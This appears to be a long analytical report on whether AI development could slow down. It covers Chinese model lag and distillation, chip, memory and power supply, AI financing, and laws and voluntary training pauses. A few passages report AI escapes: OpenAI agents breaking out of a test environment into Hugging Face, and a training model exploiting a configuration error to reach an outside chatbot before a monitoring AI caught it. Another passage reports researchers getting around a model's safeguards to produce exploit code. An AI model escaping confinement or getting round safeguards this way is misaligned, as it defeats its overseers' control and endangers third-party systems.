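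Two years later, Chinese developers, including Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and Alibaba (Qwen4-Max), are still behind. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. The real gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models private for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, despite frequent claims that China is catching up.

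The difference in hardware is much larger. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

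IFP calculates that having a sixteenth of the compute should by itself put a developer about 13 months behind. That would follow if effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year, since 16-fold growth would then take a little over a year. If effective compute grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same hardware gap would put the developer only six and a half months behind. Chinese developers would keep falling further behind only if the hardware gap kept widening.

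### Why it isn't a clean test

Chinese developers would probably be behind even without export controls, because American companies started earlier and have raised far more money. The controls therefore explain only part of the 16-fold gap, and nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them.

Chinese companies have also got around the controls by using smuggled chips and renting restricted ones from data centres in other countries. American policy has changed repeatedly. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in December it announced that it would permit sales of the more powerful H200. The controls made good chips scarcer and more expensive, but they did not come close to freezing China's supply.

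The most important complication is that Chinese developers get help from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic detected 151 million exchanges in a single campaign by Alibaba, aimed mostly at software engineering and long tasks. IFP estimates that China's lack of compute would set it back 13 months without distillation, which recovers about six and a half of them. Chinese developers can also save money by waiting for others to test a technique or by buying training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

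The current gap of about seven months therefore understates the effect of scarce hardware on a developer working alone. In a worldwide freeze, the leading companies would have nobody ahead of them to copy, so limited hardware would hurt them more than it has hurt DeepSeek or Alibaba. Still, 13 or 14 months is only a delay, and Chinese models have kept improving throughout it.

A better test may be under way, because American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90–99% fall in the data distillers can collect. ChinaTalk doubts this will last, since resellers still offer access to Claude in China and developers can learn from a model's code and actions without seeing its reasoning. If the defences hold and hardware is the main constraint, the gap should widen towards 13 months over the next year or so. If it stays near seven, either Chinese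 developers have found other ways to copy American work or better algorithms can make up for more missing hardware than IFP estimates.

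## Whether money, chips or electricity are running short

Chinese developers are short of chips because the US government restricted their supply. The rest of the industry could run into an unintended shortage, and AI companies already complain that they can't get enough computing capacity. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that even record investment wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand. So far, though, supply has grown very fast even while falling short of demand.

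### How fast computing power is growing

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, somewhat slower than its estimated average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in quarterly chip sales may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that any slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

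The leading developers are increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, and each dollar also buys more computing power every year. They can do this because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other AI models, including the systems that choose posts and adverts on social media.

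The leading AI companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry for long. If two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they will have 80% of it by early 2029. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Going from 4-fold to 2.6-fold growth would be a slowdown of about 30% on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI calculates that to avoid this slowdown, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

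This is the strongest reason to expect an unplanned slowdown, because it doesn't depend on any particular shortage. But the slowdown would be mild, and early 2029 is later than mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding.

Research could slow sooner if serving customers uses up the chips it needs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing around 10-fold. The demand figure is very rough, but if it's anywhere near right, developers will have to choose between using chips to earn money now and using them to help build the next model.

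### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor, a stack of fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading processors and does most of the packaging. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on production.

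Packaging has expanded quickly. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* lists 117,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips each) in 2023 and 370,000 in 2024, and estimates 670,000 for 2025 and 1 million for 2026. On these figures, annual growth slows from more than 3-fold to 1.5-fold. Computing power grows faster than the number of wafers because each generation of chips is more powerful.

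Memory supply has been harder to expand. Only three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* quotes an executive at one of them, Micron, who said in December 2025 that the gap between demand and supply was the worst in 25 years. According to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026), memory was still short enough this autumn to contribute to a disappointing forecast from Intel. AI buyers have also pushed up prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles, which buy memory from the same companies.

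Processor manufacturing could later become the harder limit to overcome. AI uses 12% of advanced wafers, so AI companies can still get more by outbidding phone makers. But if AI's use grows 1.5-fold a year, as packaging has in 2026, it will equal all of 2025's wafer production by about 2030. Further growth would then depend on new factories. Epoch AI estimates that a leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so a company would need to start about now to have one ready in 2030.

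### Electricity and places to build

By late 2025 AI data centres had very roughly 30 gigawatts of power capacity, as much as New York State uses at its peak. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the power capacity to run it must therefore grow about 1.9-fold a year.

Forecasters don't expect power to keep up with that. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030. If AI used all of that, its power supply would grow about 1.4-fold a year from 30 gigawatts, enough for computing capacity to grow 1.9-fold a year. LEAP's median expert forecasts 92 gigawatts at very large data centres by the end of 2030, which would allow computing capacity to grow only about 1.6-fold a year if AI's share of the power stayed the same. These are forecasts of what companies will want or build,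 so they don't prove that more is impossible, but they suggest that the exponential growth rate of AI computing could fall by a third to a half by the end of the decade.

There is little sign of this at the largest sites yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It forecasts that the trend will recover by early 2028, when two larger sites should be ready. The slowdown will be temporary if the builders keep to their schedules.

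Companies may not keep to their spending plans. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion between July and September instead of the $50 billion it had planned. It spent less because some of the companies that rent data centres to it delivered capacity late, and it expects to spend the rest in the first half of 2027.

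A new site also needs either a grid connection or its own power supply. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, much longer than most data centres. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by installing on-site generators, though that requires equipment, fuel and permits.

Local opposition could lengthen these delays. Many residents don't want a data centre nearby, especially if they expect it to raise their electricity bills. IBTimes UK reports that investors worry about tighter state restrictions on construction. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) links part of the autumn's market fall to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors expect to make building slower and costlier. A county or state can impose a moratorium, a temporary ban on new sites, but this doesn't close existing ones, and developers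 can look for land elsewhere. To slow the whole industry, moratoria would have to cover most of the places with power to spare. A few large states could make a real difference if they acted together, because developers would lose access to the best sites.

### Bigger projects take longer

Even without a shortage, computing power may grow more slowly because larger projects take longer to finish. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to go from planning a project to using it, for different sizes of investment.

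| Way to get more compute | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

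On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time. Epoch AI argues that this matters because investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and they have to wait longer to find out as the steps get bigger.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI calculates that longer lead times would push the date to about 2035, because the delays add up with each step. Average growth would fall to about 1.5-fold a year, roughly half the original exponential rate.

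So far, developers have sped up instead. OpenAI's compute spending is now growing 3-fold a year rather than 2.2-fold. Revenue has risen so quickly that investors haven't had to wait long for evidence of returns. Some builders have also beaten the usual schedules, including xAI, now part of SpaceX, which finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. This shows that lead times hadn't become the main limit by 2026. It doesn't refute the argument, because no developer has yet reached the scale at which it alone would need new chip factories.

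### An earlier prediction of a limit

CSET's forecast that rapid growth in training compute would soon end was more accurate than it first appears. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended a trend in which the compute used by the largest models doubled every 3.4 months (almost 12-fold growth a year). They calculated that a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP by mid-2026, and concluded that the trend would break well before then.

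Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. That is close to the average for 2012 to 2020 but less than half the rate that Lohn and Musser extrapolated. They expected progress to slow rather than stop.

They were less accurate about how developers would respond. They expected companies to shift towards specialised applications, and thought the difficulty of coordinating many processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. One of the biggest models of the time had used 4,480 chips, and less than three years later Colossus had 100,000. Costs and shortages prevented the most extreme growth, but engineers found ways to keep growth very fast, and AI kept improving.

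### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much more nervous in late 2026. The Nasdaq share index reached a record on 6 October and fell 5.5% on 5 November alone. By 25 November, CNA reports, an index of chip companies was 43% below its June peak. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier at $83 a share, and the price had already fallen below $74. *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's market value briefly dropped below $1 trillion. Analysts blamed rising interest rates and doubts about whether borrowing on this scale could continue.

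When a company's share price falls, the company keeps the money it has already raised, but its next round of fundraising becomes more expensive. Anthropic, for example, keeps the proceeds of its share sale whatever happens to the price afterwards.

OpenAI is trying to raise more money, and CNA reports fears that it will meet increasing resistance. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that revenue had tripled in the year to August, so two flat months are a sharp change. But one disappointing product could be the cause, since NDTV Profit attributes much of the stall to the weak debut of GPT-6.2.

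The large cloud companies are spending more than ever. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested a combined total of over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest more than $300 billion in 2027. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), from the German financial site aktiencheck, reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in its latest quarter.

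Much of this growth now depends on outside money. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found investment by the five biggest cloud companies growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew about 23%. *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more in the third quarter, including investment, than their businesses brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over.

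Those figures give a rough idea of how much a funding crisis would matter. The four companies' combined shortfall was about $27 billion, so without borrowing or using their savings, they could still have paid for about seven eighths of their investment. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a similar proportion in Bank of America's estimates for 2027, with $1,163 billion of investment and a shortfall of $163 billion.

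After an initial cut of that size, their investment could grow with their cash flow. With cash flow rising 23% a year and chips delivering about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the historical rate that Epoch AI gives, the computing power they bought would still grow about 1.6-fold a year, substantially slower than 2.5-fold. This assumes that they would keep investing everything they earn, which their shareholders might not allow.

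Smaller companies would suffer much more. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rent them out, had bonds yielding almost 18% in late November, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default. If a company like this fails, somebody else can buy or rent its chips. A stronger competitor can also get the use of chips without a bankruptcy, as when xAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

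A developer that runs short of money can also move chips from research to serving paying customers. That would help it survive but leave less compute for experiments. A funding crisis could therefore slow AI research before it affected the world's supply of chips.

In August, before the sell-off, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That is less certain now, although the companies that pay for most of the chips haven't made large cuts to their plans.

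### The AI winters

Funders have cut support for AI before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI research had fallen far short of its promises, and the government soon stopped funding most of it. The American military's research agency cut its funding during the 1970s too. A second boom followed in the 1980s, based on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Companies bought special computers to run them, but the market for those machines collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers matched their performance. Many expert systems were also expensive to maintain, and government funding fell again.

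During these "AI winters", companies closed and laboratories shrank. Some researchers stopped calling their work artificial intelligence because the name put funders off. The winters lasted for years and probably delayed AI considerably, but research continued. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM.

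The AI industry would enter a winter today in a stronger position than it did in the past. Earlier research depended heavily on government grants and hopes of future products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. Governments also treat AI chips as strategic technology, so they would have a reason to step in if private investors left. However, no government has promised to replace the hundreds of billions of dollars invested each year, and some might welcome a slowdown.

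A few university researchers could keep neural network research going in the 1980s because the experiments were cheap, but developing a frontier model now takes a company with an enormous budget. A crash that pushed several developers out of business could therefore slow frontier development a great deal, even if academic research carried on.

The installed chips would survive the crash. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip for frontier models 3.9 years after its release. They stop mainly because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity, so if few new chips were available, they would have good reason to keep using the old ones.

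### Slower growth or fewer chips

Total computing power keeps growing even when fewer new chips are sold, as long as existing ones stay in use. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, most of the installed computing power is recent, and another year of sales at the current rate increases the total by about 90%. The following table shows how the total would grow if sales changed suddenly, ignoring chips that wear out.

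| Sales of computing power | Total after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5× | 6.3× | 15.6× |
| Stay at the current level | 1.9× | 2.8× | 3.7× |
| Fall by half and stay there | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.4× |
| Fall by 90% and stay there | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |

Even if chip sales fell by half, the world would have more than twice today's computing power after three years. A crash that bad would slow AI progress substantially, but it would be far smaller than the tenfold cut that makes progress about six times slower in the AI Futures Project's model.

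A war over Taiwan could create conditions close to those in the bottom row of the table. Fighting or a blockade could stop TSMC's factories there, and a wider conflict could interrupt memory production in South Korea. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but they couldn't replace the lost production quickly. Huawei's separate manufacturing chain in China supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

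Such a war would stop most new supply, but the number of chips in American and Chinese data centres would fall only gradually, as they broke down. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, more than half would still be working after six years.

AI compute would fall rapidly only if somebody destroyed data centres, cut off their electricity or took their chips. A war could destroy data centres or cut their power, but there are many of them. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so disabling all of them would still leave more than half. Long power cuts would affect more sites at once, but the chips would work again when the electricity returned.

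Among plausible events not aimed at AI, a war over Taiwan would slow AI progress the most, and its effect would depend greatly on when it began. If it began in 2027, developers might have to work for years with little more than that year's computing power. If it began in 2030, they would have perhaps ten times as much, and AI might already be doing most of the research.

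## What laws and voluntary pauses have done so far

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or China limits how capable a model may become. Most of the rules require developers to report what they are doing, and a few let a government restrict the use or sale of a model. The only interruptions to frontier training have been voluntary and have lasted days or weeks.

### What the laws require

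The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but the developer could comply and still train its next model.

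The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to limiting training. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company writes its own definition of "acceptable".

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act, hardly affects whether the Act could slow the development of advanced AI, because it left the duties for general-purpose models in place. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as screening job applicants and products such as medical devices.

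California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing every 15 minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

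California and New York both considered stronger laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated its removal. The framework a company writes to comply with the law that remains may not describe how it actually manages risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy.

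The US has no federal law on frontier models. A 2023 order by President Biden made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an order Trump issued on 2 June 2026 gives intelligence agencies a role in testing new models for risks. The White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei notes that it encourages companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

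China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment that mostly concerns content. The rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't restrain a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those standards could cover training, but they are only planned and don't yet limit it.

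| Rule | Reporting or testing | Use | Release | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | Bans some uses | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No limit on capability |
| California SB 53 | Required | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Required from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Agencies test new models | No | No | No |
| US export controls on models | No | Can bar foreign nationals | Can block it in effect | No direct limit |
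| China's generative AI rules | Registration | Restricts content | Assessment before many public launches | Rules on data, not capability |

### Why efficient models escape the thresholds

Lawmakers count training operations because the number is easy to estimate before anyone has tested the model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion pieces of text uses about 10^26 operations.

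Algorithmic progress soon makes a computation threshold outdated. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls 10-fold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two years. By then a developer could match today's best models without reaching either the Californian or the European threshold.

By Kaplan's account, most of this year's Claude models already fall below the compute threshold in California's law, so some of the most capable models in the world may not count as frontier models under a law written for them. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to qualify. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

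So far, a developer that stays under a threshold avoids only some tests and paperwork. This loophole would matter far more if a government used the same threshold as a cap. In June Amodei published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. SiliconANGLE reports that he wanted any model above a compute threshold to be independently investigated before its public launch. By November he preferred thresholds based on what a model can do.

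### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has shown that it can act quickly without a new law. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

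The government never published the order, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the most likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one this broad.

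The government recalled Fable 5 in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around its safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it's right, the government recalled a model for something that many others could also do.

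Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access the next day.

The order restricted access for 19 days and didn't stop any training. It could have slowed research a little because, read literally, it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's best models. A similar order covering unreleased models could do much more damage to a company that employs many foreigners. But the government was using a power meant for exports and had stated no standard for when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic objected that treating every company the same way would halt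 nearly all new releases.

### Calls for a pause, and the pauses that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause, and within four months Musk had launched a new AI company, xAI. In October 2025 the institute organised a broader statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No government has adopted the ban. In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed their own public statement, which pressured their employers but didn't bind them.

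Anthropic once pledged never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Fortune (2026) reports that it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". In June Anthropic said it would be willing to slow down if its rivals did too. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

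That prediction proved wrong about two months later, when OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing down. In July, its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios described the pause more narrowly, as two weeks without some kinds of reinforcement learning.

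The second pause came after a model in training, supposedly cut off from the internet, exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, another AI system monitoring the training noticed the contact. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI had set its own agents to attack the few remaining connections, and that they found weaknesses in almost every one.

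Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run was different because, the company says, no incident prompted it. The run is now due in January, or later if the company's security isn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped the company fix over 18,000 security issues. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security work, and over 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

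| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some frontier training | Other research, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra in early September | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | Service to customers | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | At least six weeks |

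The companies gave something up by pausing, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within seven weeks of restarting, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the month in which the delayed training run should have begun. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The basic reason for the low estimate is sound. Research into better methods continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use whatever the researchers find.

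Companies have also held back finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from general release between February and June, and Amodei said the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Withholding a model can hurt a company more than a short training pause does, even though research continues.

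### A waiting period, and OpenAI's reply

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks Congress for rules that do not exist in current American law. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step if the danger to the public were unacceptable.

The most specific proposal would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one. Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait.

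Research continues during a 60-day wait because staff keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the wait applies to every new generation, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay it by 37 days.

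Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the real danger. Even if research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, that would add up to only 12 weeks. Amodei's proposal would need a much longer wait to gain the extra year or two he had hoped for in September, and the agency would have the power to impose one.

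OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether humans can reliably monitor what the model does. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

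In principle this is stricter than a waiting period, which always ends, because a developer that couldn't meet OpenAI's safety test would have to stop. Perplexity also avoids the weakness of compute thresholds, since a better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if training compute stays the same. But later training can make a model more capable than its pretraining results suggest, as with the three Claude Sonnet models. A limit on perplexity alone would miss such gains, so the "other evaluations" that OpenAI wants to use alongside it would have to detect them. OpenAI also gives no numerical limit and doesn't say who would enforce one or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

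### The case against the proposals

Critics suspect that both companies are advertising. Anthropic appealed for a slowdown in June, just after it filed confidentially for its share sale, and published the essay 11 days after going public on 19 November. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay to investors in October, as a business risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. These are good reasons to distrust the publicity, but the October filing makes the delay more credible, because a false statement to investors can lead to lawsuits. None of this shows whether the proposed law is a good one.

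A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025. UA.News reports that a bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, giving critics new material. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while this argument is happening in public.

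Amodei's published terms also give little support to the charge that Anthropic is seeking protection. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the rules. A company looking for protection would ask for the opposite. Anthropic could still afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up could, so the details of the final bill matter more than the essay. thezvi worries that the audits would be too weak, since the large companies already test their models and could learn to satisfy an assessor.

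Many opponents say that slowing down would let China take the lead. Amodei agrees that a full pause would risk this, but thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, especially if it tightens its controls on chips. Lifland's estimates support him on the waiting period, which would use up two to five months of a lead of about seven. Chinese developers also learn a lot from American models, so slowing American development would probably slow them too. Lifland accepts that China limits what America can do alone, but he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

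Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. Competitors who agree to restrict output can break American law, and an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to stop training might count as restricting output. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September. The pause hasn't happened, and antitrust is only one possible reason. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei suggests limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

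### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely. A bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and UA.News reports that he was sceptical of calls to slow down. States can pass stricter laws in the meantime, unless Congress stops them.

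Even if Congress passed a waiting period, it might take effect too late. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, while California's took effect just over three months after the governor signed it. A waiting period passed by Congress in mid-2027 would take effect that autumn on California's schedule and around the end of 2028 on New York's. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding falls between the two, in mid-2028. Lifland's estimate of the delay assumes that the rule applies from January 2027, so a later start would probably make the delay shorter.

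## Whether an agreed halt could hold, and what happens when it ends

Even a strict American law would leave developers in other countries free to carry on, so a worldwide halt would need an international agreement. Scientists and governments have stopped or avoided other technologies, with mixed results.

### Four technologies that people held back

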